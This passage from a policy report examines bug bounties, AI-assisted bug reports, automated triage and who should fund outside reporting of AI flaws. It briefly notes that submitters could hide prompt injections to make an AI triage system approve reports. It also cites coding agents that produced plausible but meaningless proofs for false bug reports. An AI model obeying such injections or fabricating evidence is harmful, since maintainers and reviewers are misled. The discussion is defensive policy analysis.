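There is good evidence that reviewers learn more from a demonstration than from good writing. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The odds that maintainers confirmed a report were more than twice as high when people used AI to reproduce the failure, after adjusting for factors such as the project and how the bug was found. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference. Most were ordinary bug reports rather than bounty claims, so the incentives were different.

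But AI can also produce worthless demonstrations. Maintainers in the same study rejected about 24% of the AI-generated ones they assessed, compared with 5% of the others. *AnyPoC* (2026) tested two general-purpose coding agents on false bug reports, and they failed to reject 96% and 85% of them. The agents usually produced a plausible demonstration that proved nothing. Reviewers therefore need to run the submitted code themselves, preferably in an isolated environment because it may be malicious.

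Strict proof requirements can also exclude real flaws. Oyama and colleagues describe how reviewers closed the security company GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys without a reward because they wanted proof of exploitation. Providing that proof would have meant attacking someone's system. A program should accept safer evidence in such cases.

Liu and colleagues followed their own advice when they submitted 53 reports of bugs found by AI, checking the claims and making sure each bug could be reproduced. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports, or 70%, compared with about 26% in the main dataset. The result shows what good researchers can achieve with AI, but the team was unusually careful, so a program should not expect the same rate from the public.

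### Automated triage

General-purpose AI models have been poor at spotting invalid reports. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 on public HackerOne reports and found that it caught only about 28% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 9% of the valid ones. At those rates, a program that received 1,770 invalid reports and 30 valid ones would still have to check almost 1,300 invalid reports, and would lose about three valid ones. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but some of its mistakes came from not knowing what each program covered, and a better model would need that information too.

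Elastic gave its AI system detailed rules about its own products, including which features are supposed to send requests to other servers, since researchers often report these features as flaws. HackerOne's AI first removes some reports. Elastic's system then assesses the rest, and a second AI reviewer makes its own assessment before reading the Elastic system's conclusions. If a report seems worth testing, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. Processing a typical report costs about $2, and a person still makes the final decision.

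On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because if the engineers had rejected 70% of those reports, a system that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. In an earlier test on 300 reports, the engineers had accepted only 68% of the reports the system recommended accepting. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many valid reports the system rejected, which would matter more to researchers.

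Even so, the savings could be large. In the invented example, triaging 1,800 reports by hand costs $288,000. If an AI system assessed each one for $2 and a person then spent 15 minutes on it, the total would be $39,600. Almost all of that would pay for the person's time, so a company would be tempted to remove the human check, but then nobody would notice when the system rejected a good report.

Other companies report similar gains with less evidence. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a system at the software company Splunk that was up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which could take two or three hours per report. Nitu declined to give an accuracy figure, arguing that it would mean little without a properly defined test. In *56% Faster Validation*, Pearson, a senior product marketing manager at HackerOne, reports that security teams accept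 recommendations from the company's AI 94% of the time. But reviewers see the recommendation before deciding, so they may sometimes agree with a mistake.

Senders can also try to influence an AI reviewer. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that models make systematic errors when they judge severity from researchers' own accounts, so senders could learn which wording gets a higher rating. They might also include a prompt injection to make the system approve a report. Elastic limits the damage by keeping its HackerOne credentials away from the AI and not letting it reply to researchers or pay them.

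### Paying for patches and running contests

When Google paused most of its open-source bounty, it pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements rather than just reports of flaws. This could help projects that already know about more flaws than they can fix. It also gives careless senders less to gain. If a $500 reward were split into $150 for the finding and $350 for a fix that the maintainers accept, someone who can't write a good fix would need a 3.3% chance of acceptance, instead of 1%, to cover the $5 cost of a report.

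But AI can write bad patches as easily as bad reports, and maintainers have to review the patches too. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg said in February 2026 that the patches AI tools proposed for curl were never good. Programs should probably pay only after maintainers accept the patch. Google's October notice included no figures on how well its patch rewards work.

A timed contest limits how long reports keep arriving but doesn't necessarily improve them. One of Cohen's readers described a contest in which judges found only a few valid issues in hundreds of reports. Only about 12% of the reports in the Pentagon's 2016 contest were valid. Contests save much more work when the organiser can score them automatically, as Huntr does with its mock AI agents. Automatic scoring works only if a computer can recognise a successful attack, and such a contest doesn't give people a way to report flaws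 they find after it ends.

### Which methods suit AI flaws?

Requiring proof is harder when an attack works only some of the time. Someone could run an AI agent until it made an ordinary mistake, then submit a recording of that run as proof and leave out the others.

Asking researchers to state their attack's success rate would help. If a researcher claims that an attack works half the time, a reviewer can run it five times. An attack with that success rate would work at least once in 97% of five-run tests, whereas a mistake that the agent makes in 1% of runs without any attack would show up in only 5% of them. This lets the reviewer reject most false claims quickly without requiring every attack to work half the time. Lower claimed rates need more runs, but a computer can do most of them cheaply, though a person may still have to decide whether the result is harmful.

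Deposits are a worse fit because the rules for AI flaws are often vague. An honest researcher, like the one in the table with a 45% chance of acceptance, may not know whether the company will consider a behaviour harmful or in scope. A program should publish clear rules and examples of past decisions before requiring deposits. GitHub, for instance, tells researchers that it generally won't treat a prompt injection as a flaw if the user chose to give the AI tool the content that contained it. Researchers may disagree with that rule, but they can avoid wasting time and money on such reports.

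Screening by reputation score is especially likely to exclude useful people. A biologist or a speaker of a rare language may notice something about a model that security specialists miss, but probably has no HackerOne score. Variety matters for ordinary software too. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group had about a 95% chance of finding them all together.

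An open program could let anyone submit an attack for automatic testing and have people review only those that work. Jailbreaks involving dangerous biology would need tighter access, since the test itself could produce harmful information. Patch rewards would help less with AI flaws because outsiders can't retrain a company's private model, though they could still supply test cases for checking whether a fix works.

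### A flood of valid reports

Better screening solves only part of the problem. Submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches h1 Validation to tackle AI flaws* (2026). The share that posed a genuine threat stayed at about 25%, so companies had many more real flaws to fix.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source projects. Among AI-involved reports that received a clear verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by about five percentage points per quarter. But the share without a clear verdict grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those reports were recent, but maintainers may also have been falling behind.

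The table uses an invented example to show how much even a perfect filter could save. In this example, the filter is free and removes every invalid report before triage.

| Annual cost | 1,800 reports, 30 valid | 1,800 reports, 90 valid |
|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | $416,000 | $572,000 |
| With a perfect filter | $132,800 | $298,400 |

The sponsor originally budgeted $224,000. The filter brings the cost well below that if there are 30 valid reports, but with 90 the program is still $74,400 over budget, even though nobody spends time on worthless reports.

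Programs can reduce some of the work caused by valid reports. GitHub now gives merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings that lead to a fix. Duplicates also create a lot of work, since people using similar AI tools may find the same flaw. Linux creator Linus Torvalds has argued that private reporting makes this worse because researchers can't see what others have sent. Public reporting of minor flaws would let them check for duplicates first, as they now can at curl.

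But someone still has to fix the serious flaws. In the example with 90 valid reports, the fixes alone cost $144,000 a year, and better screening can't reduce that.

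## Who should pay for outside reports of AI flaws?

Even a program with a perfect filter needs money for rewards, fixes and staff, and whoever provides it gets only part of the benefit. When a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer can protect its customers and its reputation. The report may also protect people who have never used the product, as well as other developers whose models have the same weakness, if they learn of it.

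### Why a single payer may spend too little

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and its supplier can't easily exclude anyone. A warning about a jailbreak that works on many models meets the first condition, because five developers can act on it as easily as one. It meets the second only if it reaches all of them.

Suppose a program looks for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models and shares what it finds. It costs $1 million a year and gives each of five developers $400,000 of benefit, for example by reducing misuse and emergencies. The total benefit is $2 million, but a developer that paid for the whole program would lose $600,000, so no developer would fund it alone.

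They could share the cost, but each developer does best if the others pay.

| Developers sharing the cost | Each contributor pays | Each contributor's net gain | Net gain for each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | −$600,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | −$100,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 | $333,000 | $67,000 | $400,000 |
| 4 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 | $200,000 | $200,000 | n/a |

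If four or five developers contribute, one can leave and the others will still find the program worth paying for. With only three contributors, the program ends if one leaves, because the remaining two would each lose $100,000 by continuing it. A voluntary fund in this example therefore tends to shrink to three contributors, and it collapses if any of them can no longer pay. The developers could avoid this with conditional pledges, in which each pays only if all five do. A developer that left would then lose its $200,000 gain.

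Even if all five developers joined a fund, they would ignore benefits to the public. Suppose another $100,000 of testing would be worth $15,000 to each developer and $60,000 to the public. The total benefit would be $135,000, but the developers would receive only $75,000, which is less than the cost, so they would not pay for the extra testing.

This argument is much stronger for flaws that could harm anyone, such as universal jailbreaks involving biological weapons, than for flaws that mostly harm one company's customers. If a prompt injection lets attackers steal data through a company's assistant, for example, most of the victims are its customers, so the company has good commercial reasons to pay for the report.

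Rivals benefit only if they hear about the flaw. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the information-sharing agreement its members signed in March 2025 can cover jailbreaks, but a developer outside the Forum may never receive the warning.

### Charging the developer

AI companies provide most of the money for reports of flaws in their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, pay people who report jailbreaks of their models. This is fair, since the developer earns the revenue and chose when to release the product. It is also practical, because no other company has to agree and only the developer can retrain a private model. If reports are expensive, the developer has a reason to test more carefully before release.

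British officials have encouraged this approach. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help reduce attacks on safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

A developer will tend to pay for the flaws that cost it money, and it can narrow the scope or cut the rewards when its priorities change. It also judges reports that may embarrass it. Some developers give their models away and have little revenue to pay for a bounty.

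Liability law could bring a developer's interests closer to the public's. In the example, suppose a court could make a developer pay for $700,000 of harm that the program would have prevented. The program would then be worth $1.1 million to that developer, which would fund it alone. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that governments should consider such laws for commercial software suppliers.

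Liability could also backfire, because a company that expects a lawsuit over a known flaw may prefer not to invite reports. A liability law would work better if it treated ignoring a report as worse than receiving one, so that a company with a well-run program had a stronger defence in court.

### Pooled funds for open-source software

The largest pooled funds in this field support open-source software, which AI products also rely on. Alpha-Omega is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000 each.

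That month, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), Alpha-Omega and its sister organisation OpenSSF received another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent company and Microsoft owns GitHub, so decisions at just five companies could end all seven contributions.

The $12.5 million is less than Google alone paid bounty researchers in 2025, but it pays for different work. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF plan to help maintainers triage and fix the flaws that people and AI tools report to them. An Amazon security director credited Alpha-Omega with enabling fixes for critical vulnerabilities in Node.js. Ten days after the new grants, Node.js lost its rewards for people who find flaws when the Internet Bug Bounty paused, but Alpha-Omega's funding did not stop.

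That was probably the less harmful one to lose, given how many reports open-source projects were receiving. But paying for fixes doesn't guarantee that there are people to make them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought OpenSSF could help because it had the people and resources to support overworked maintainers with triage.

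Alpha-Omega also funds checks on AI software. In October 2026 it announced the results of a security audit of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The security company X41 D-Sec carried out the audit. An audit like this has a known price and end date, but it doesn't give other researchers an ongoing reason to look for flaws.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched a more ambitious pool called Akrites. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined and promised engineers, expertise or money. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding. The Linux Foundation (2026) says Akrites has a shared team that coordinates reports and fixes with maintainers. If an important package has no active maintainer, the team will fix it itself.

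This is a good use of a pool because one fix protects everyone who runs the software and no single user has much reason to pay for it. But Linux distributors already do similar work. In August, a contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) pointed out that they have long shared unpublished flaws through a private list. The contributor warned that Akrites could create parallel processes and split the community unless the two groups cooperate.

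Akrites also keeps its work confidential until fixes are ready, and it plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install them before attackers exploit the flaws. That is sensible, but a small company outside these arrangements may learn about a flaw later than a large bank.

### Paying in model access

AI developers have offered open-source projects far more in model use than in cash. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) reports that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus cash donations of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, though large companies such as Apple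 and Microsoft could use them too.

Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argues that free access matters because only rich organisations could previously afford the best security tools. The offer also includes help with fixing flaws. Kroah-Hartman, who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

curl's experience was less impressive. Alpha-Omega handled the offer to open-source projects and invited Stenberg to take part. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's account, which Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, says that the security team spent several hours on them and ended up with one. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The credits paid for the search, while the maintainers did the triage.

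Other projects had a similar problem on a much larger scale. The Next Web (2026) reported that Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching couldn't keep pace. By Moussouris's count, maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard, about 6%. Some of the reports were probably recent, but flaws were clearly being found faster than maintainers were fixing them.

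Anthropic's next fund put more emphasis on repairs. In August the company promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The grants are for patching flaws, automating that work and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. This should help more than another round of scanning. But credits don't cover a maintainer's living expenses, and somebody still has to review each patch. Anthropic also benefits when projects build their security work around its models, so the credits are partly a way to win customers.

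### Governments as sponsors

A government has the best reason to pay for reports whose benefits go mainly to the public. It also has no product to protect when it judges them. The UK AISI has come closest to doing this for AI flaws. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it was the main sponsor of a contest, hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 prize pool, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

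The contest dealt well with several of the problems that make researchers distrust developers' programs. AI judges gave an instant verdict on each attack, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to experts from the UK and US institutes. The models were anonymous, which made it harder to favour a particular company. Participants had to keep their attacks private for only 30 days after the event. The organisers also reserved $5,000 for people who had never succeeded in one of these contests, with $100 for each of the first 50 who did.

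Gray Swan counted 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to less than $3 per success, but many successes were variations on the same attack, so useful reports may cost governments more. The results still suggest that a modest public prize, combined with developers' money and automatic judging, can produce a lot of evidence about how models fail.

Someone who discovered an attack in May would have had to wait for another contest. Gray Swan announced a larger one in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from the company and leading AI developers. No safety institute seems to have funded a permanent bounty for AI flaws. The UK AISI opened what it called a bounty in November 2024, but the program paid people £100 to £200 per hour of development to build tests of AI systems, not to report flaws in them.

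Public money can also disappear for political reasons, as the repeated uncertainty over CVE's contract showed. A government that pays for reports may want a say in who sees them. Researchers who distrust its intelligence agencies might refuse to tell it about an unpatched flaw, even for a good reward.

### Gold Eagle and its critics

The US government's main new effort funds coordination instead of rewards. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with help from other agencies. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle in mid-July. It mainly handles flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software, not harmful behaviour by AI models.

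Reports go into VINCE, a system that the CERT Coordination Center runs. Software analyses and ranks them before the center's staff contact suppliers. Gold Eagle is also supposed to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, confirm that flaws are real, and help people get patches quickly. The order's list of tasks does not include paying researchers.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, according to the passage of the order that Paul Hastings quotes in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything.

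Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that removes duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough funding for the analysts it would need. Without more money, reports might wait weeks or months. The White House (2026) said the project would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which doesn't suggest a large new budget.

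If a program receives 1,000 reports a month and staff can review 600, then after six months 2,400 are waiting, which is four months of work. Every new report would have to wait behind them unless reviewers moved it ahead. Attackers might find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

Critics also questioned who was in charge. The order gave the Treasury the lead, partly because large banks were early users of Anthropic's Mythos models. Moussouris objected that researchers and suppliers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, while the Treasury had no such relationships. At launch, the administration did not specify which agency would handle daily operations. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

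Alex Stamos, now security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, went further and saw no need for a government clearinghouse. He said private companies were doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already tasked with warning people about flaws. These two points are slightly at odds, since rebuilding CISA would also cost public money, but both are objections to building something new.

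Some of these projects duplicate each other. Besides Akrites, the security company Chainguard has created a coordination service called Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. Moussouris found that Gold Eagle overlaps with all three. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, hoped the projects would work together and expected a flowchart for deciding whom to tell first. A flowchart may work for large companies with legal departments, but a volunteer with one bug report is more likely to contact only the maintainer.

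A shared store of unpatched flaws is also a valuable target for attackers, who could learn about flaws in hundreds of products from a single break-in. Funders therefore have to pay for security before the store takes in large numbers of reports.

The critics saw the most value in the later stages. A government knows which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a hospital or a power company which patch matters most. Lorenc considered this a really important role for the government. The role also fits the economic argument, since a hospital that installs a patch in time protects many people who will never pay a software company.

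### Philanthropy

A foundation can pay for reports about companies that would rather not receive them, and it doesn't need a commercial return. It could also support work on models whose developers have no money for a bounty. The Ford Foundation, for example, was an early contributor to the Internet Bug Bounty.

The AI Safety Fund is the nearest equivalent for AI. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. But it gives research grants, not rewards for reports. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend the rest of its money on narrowly defined research projects.

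The fund's history also shows that a reliable sponsor isn't enough. The Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that first administered the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over, which kept the fund going but put an industry body in charge of money that philanthropists had given partly to support independent work.

Foundations usually prefer starting new projects to covering recurring costs. They could still be useful sponsors for an independent appeals panel, or for the first two years of a clearinghouse if someone has already agreed to pay for the third year.

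### Customers and insurers

Banks and telephone companies lose money when software they depend on fails, and they can afford to help. Several have joined Akrites. Ericsson is contributing money and staff as a premier member, Vodafone has promised funding and expertise, and Citi and JPMorganChase are also founding members. Their involvement may improve how the money is spent. JPMorganChase's security chief wants to measure success by how many systems have been patched, since a published patch protects only those who install it.

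Large customers can also make suppliers pay. A bank that buys an AI assistant could write into the contract that the supplier must run a bounty, answer reports within a set time and keep a reserve for rewards. Moussouris recommends a related idea, contractual liability for suppliers. Such contract terms require no new law, and a few big buyers might be enough to change a supplier's behaviour toward everyone.

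Customers will pay mainly for reports of flaws that affect their own use of AI. A bank cares much more about stolen account data than about instructions for making a virus. Many of the people whom AI flaws could harm are not customers of AI companies and have no contract to negotiate.

Charging for fixes can also divide customers. Lightwell avoids the free-rider problem by charging for its service, and IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to it, according to a SecurityWeek headline. But anyone who doesn't subscribe may have to wait for a free fix. RapidFort's chief executive, Mehran Farimani, warned at the launch of Akrites against splitting open-source software behind "proprietary walls". RapidFort competes in this market, but the concern is reasonable.

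Insurers have a similar incentive in theory. An insurer that covers losses from AI failures would pay fewer claims if its clients fixed flaws sooner, so it could offer lower premiums to companies with good reporting programs. Paying for reports directly makes less sense, because an insurer with 5% of the market would get about 5% of the savings from fixing a widely shared flaw, and its competitors would get the rest. No founding member of Akrites is an insurer.

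### A compulsory levy

A levy would solve the free-rider problem by making payment compulsory. Suppose the five developers in the example have revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. A levy of 0.001% of revenue would raise the $1 million. The largest developer would pay $400,000 and just break even, while the smallest would pay $20,000 and gain a net $380,000. Developers could avoid the levy only by leaving the market.

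No country appears to have such a levy for vulnerability reports, but other industries have something similar. In April 2025, Great Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy that pays for research, prevention and treatment. Moussouris has proposed requiring companies that sell closed-source software products to give a percentage of their profit to the open-source libraries they use. She considers voluntary investment "clearly not sufficient".

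If AI developers were charged a share of their profit, one with hundreds of millions of users could still make a loss and pay nothing. A levy on revenue would be harder to avoid, but it would miss developers that give their models away and would need some exemption for small companies.

A bigger difficulty is deciding how to spend the money. The operator of a levy has a secure income whether or not it does good work, and the companies that pay will lobby for projects they like. Some may cut their own bounties because they feel they have already paid. A government could let companies deduct their spending on outside reports from the levy, but it would then have to stop them from relabelling ordinary security work as outside reporting. For a $1 million program, the arguments and paperwork could easily cost more than the program itself. A levy makes sense only for something much larger, such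 as permanent funding for triage and fixes across open-source software.

### Dividing the bill

The best payer may be different for each cost. A company should pay to fix its own model, but it may not be the right sponsor for a database that its rivals also use.

| Cost | Flaw in one developer's own model | Jailbreak that works on several developers' models | Flaw in open-source AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
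| Rewards | Developer | Pooled fund, with public money for the gravest risks | Pooled fund or large users |
| Triage | Developer, with outside appeals | Shared team, then a short check by each developer | Pooled fund that pays staff |
| Remediation | Developer | Each developer for its own model | Pooled fund and large users |
| Shared infrastructure | Government and industry | Government and industry | Government and industry |

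Developers could save money by sharing the work of triaging reports. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from five developers, and each spends ten hours on the report at $80 an hour. Triage then costs $4,000 in total. If a shared team did the ten hours of work once and passed on the result, and each developer then needed only two hours to check its own model, the total would fall to 20 hours, or $1,600.

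Sharing a program could also raise the reward. Five developers that each contribute $10,000 can offer a researcher $50,000 for one report, and the researcher doesn't have to submit it five times. The developers would need to pay the money in before the program opens, though, to avoid what happened at the Internet Bug Bounty, where rewards fell when sponsors' contributions did.

Shared infrastructure, such as a common severity scale or a register of flaws, is the hardest cost to leave to any one payer, because everyone can use it and a company gains little by paying for it alone. The Frontier Model Forum has made a start with *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a way to compare the danger of different cyber jailbreaks. A document like that is fairly cheap, but a register needs staff every year, so it suits a government contract backed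 by contributions from companies according to their size.

### What does the law require?

Current rules require companies to report a good deal to governments but place far fewer requirements on them to listen to outsiders. The table covers the main rules in Europe and the United States. The EU code and the White House accord are voluntary.

| Rule | Channel for outside reports | Outside tests or audits | Paid rewards |
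|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for security flaws | For some higher-risk products | Optional |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for security issues | Independent evaluation in most cases | Lists bug bounties as a security measure but sets no amount |
| California's SB 53 | State channel for critical safety incidents | No, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors | No |
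| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers must report serious incidents to the state | No | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Not among its main terms | Outside auditors | Not among its main terms |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, although most of these duties don't apply until December 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act covers weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, so it gives researchers little help with a model that produces dangerous instructions.

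The EU's code of practice, which developers of the most capable models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to calling for a bounty. But the relevant part of the code is about protecting models from theft and tampering, so a signatory could follow it and still exclude jailbreaks, as most open programs do.

California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition mostly covers events that have already caused serious harm. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that hasn't harmed anyone would usually have nothing to report. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns, but it doesn't require one for outsiders.

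President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to measures on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Standards for controls are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

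Audits can't replace bounties, because the company chooses the auditors and agrees to what they examine. But auditors could make bounties more trustworthy at little cost by checking how many outside reports a company received, how long it took to answer them and whether it paid what it had promised. The January standards could include these checks.

*Companies Commit to White House's Call for Secure and Trusted AI*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, describes voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, including commitments on reporting vulnerabilities in AI systems. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI systems to their existing bounties. Nobody could enforce the promise, and each company could decide which flaws to pay for.

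Future laws may have the same gap. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to undermine a system's security without authorisation. If Congress based a reporting duty on that definition, the duty might leave out most jailbreaks, as CVE's rules do.

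## Which institutions for outside reporting have lasted, and why?

The law requires so little outside reporting that most programs last only as long as someone chooses to fund them. Six well-known programs have lasted between 10 and 50 years, three of which pay for reports.

| Institution | Began | Who pays | Who judges reports | What reporters get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1976 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | NASA | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
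| CERT Coordination Center | 1988 | US government | Its own staff at Carnegie Mellon University | Credit and help with suppliers |
| Mozilla's bounty | 2004 | Donors at first, now Mozilla | A Mozilla committee | Money and credit |
| Zero Day Initiative | 2005 | A security company | The company's staff | Money, with credit or anonymity |
| Google's reward program | 2010 | Google | Google | Money and credit |
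| US Defense Department's disclosure program | 2016 | Defense Department | The department's Cyber Crime Center | Credit and permission to test |

The best explanation for why these six institutions lasted is that the payer usually needs the reports for its own work, and the operator can limit how much work the reports create. No single feature explains all six cases.

### Mozilla's bounty

Mozilla started its bug bounty with outside funding on August 2, 2004, offering $500 for each critical flaw in its software. According to Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004), the first funds came from Linspire, a Linux company, and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, who also promised to match the first $5,000 in public donations. Six weeks later, Mozilla (2004) reported that more than 400 people had given over $10,000, enough for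 20 rewards.

Mozilla's reward program stayed small for years. In its first six years, about 80 researchers reported more than 120 flaws, according to LinuxSecurity's *More than 1 in 10 Mozilla bug finders turn down cash*. Even if Mozilla had paid $500 for each flaw, it would have spent only about $10,000 a year. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla paid nearly $1 million for roughly 350 flaws between 2017 and 2019, or over $300,000 a year. No later total seems to be public.

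Mozilla now pays the rewards itself, from income that has long come mostly from search-engine deals, above all with Google. It says in its *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* that it wants people to find more flaws so that its products become safer. It limits the cost by paying only for flaws in the products and services it offers to ordinary users. The bounty continued after Mozilla laid off about 250 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, in August 2020.

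Under Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program*, a committee sets the rewards with help from the engineers who work on the affected code. Researchers can read and join the internal discussion of their own report, including discussion of its severity. The committee makes the final decision, but researchers can see how it was reached.

Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* also offers unusually generous legal protection. Its safe harbor covers people who break the rules by accident or in good faith. If someone else sues a researcher who followed the rules, Mozilla is willing to tell the court that it authorised the work on its own systems.

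In 2026 Mozilla faced the same rise in AI-assisted reports as other programs, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). It kept paying for reports but became more selective. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) explains the new rules, which require a simple test that reproduces the flaw and reserve the top reward, now $20,000, for attacks that break out of the browser's strongest protections.

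Another change gives Mozilla's own automated tools seven days to find a flaw, because some researchers had been rushing to report bugs that the tools would soon have caught. In June a contributor went further and proposed halving the rewards for memory corruption, a common class of browser flaw (tomrittervg (2026), in *Bug Bounty Policy Changes*).

### Google's main reward program

Google's program has grown much faster. It paid over $2 million in 2015 and over $6 million in total since 2010, according to Fortune's *Here's How Much Google Paid Out to Security Researchers Last Year* (2016). Its rewards rose from $11.8 million in 2024 to $17.1 million in 2025, bringing the total to $81.6 million, heise reported.

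Google funds the program and judges the reports itself. The reports help it protect products that billions of people use, and the rewards came to only about 0.004% of parent company Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion.

AI flaws are still a small part of Google's vulnerability reward program. The dedicated AI program has paid $350,000, compared with $3.7 million for Chrome, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

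Google has both raised and lowered its rewards as conditions changed. In August 2012, Google (2012) said that outside reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had dropped significantly. It took this as a sign that flaws were getting harder to find, so it added bonuses of $1,000 or more.

In spring 2026, Google cut its Chrome rewards. At the same time, it raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and gave priority to flaws that AI tools have trouble finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

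In October, Google partly reversed its cuts to Chrome bug rewards. Anyone who had reported a flaw after April 30 and was still in the queue would be paid at the new, higher rates (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). By contrast, the Internet Bug Bounty had applied lower rates in May to claims it already held.

The main program also continued when Google closed most of its open-source rewards in October. A large sponsor can end one part of a program and keep the rest, so a program with a long unbroken history may still have stopped rewarding some researchers.

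### The Zero Day Initiative changes owners

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys information about flaws in other companies' products. The networking company 3Com launched it in 2005 through its TippingPoint division, which sold devices for blocking network attacks. HP bought 3Com in 2010 and sold TippingPoint to the security company Trend Micro in 2016. The program now operates under Trend's TrendAI brand.

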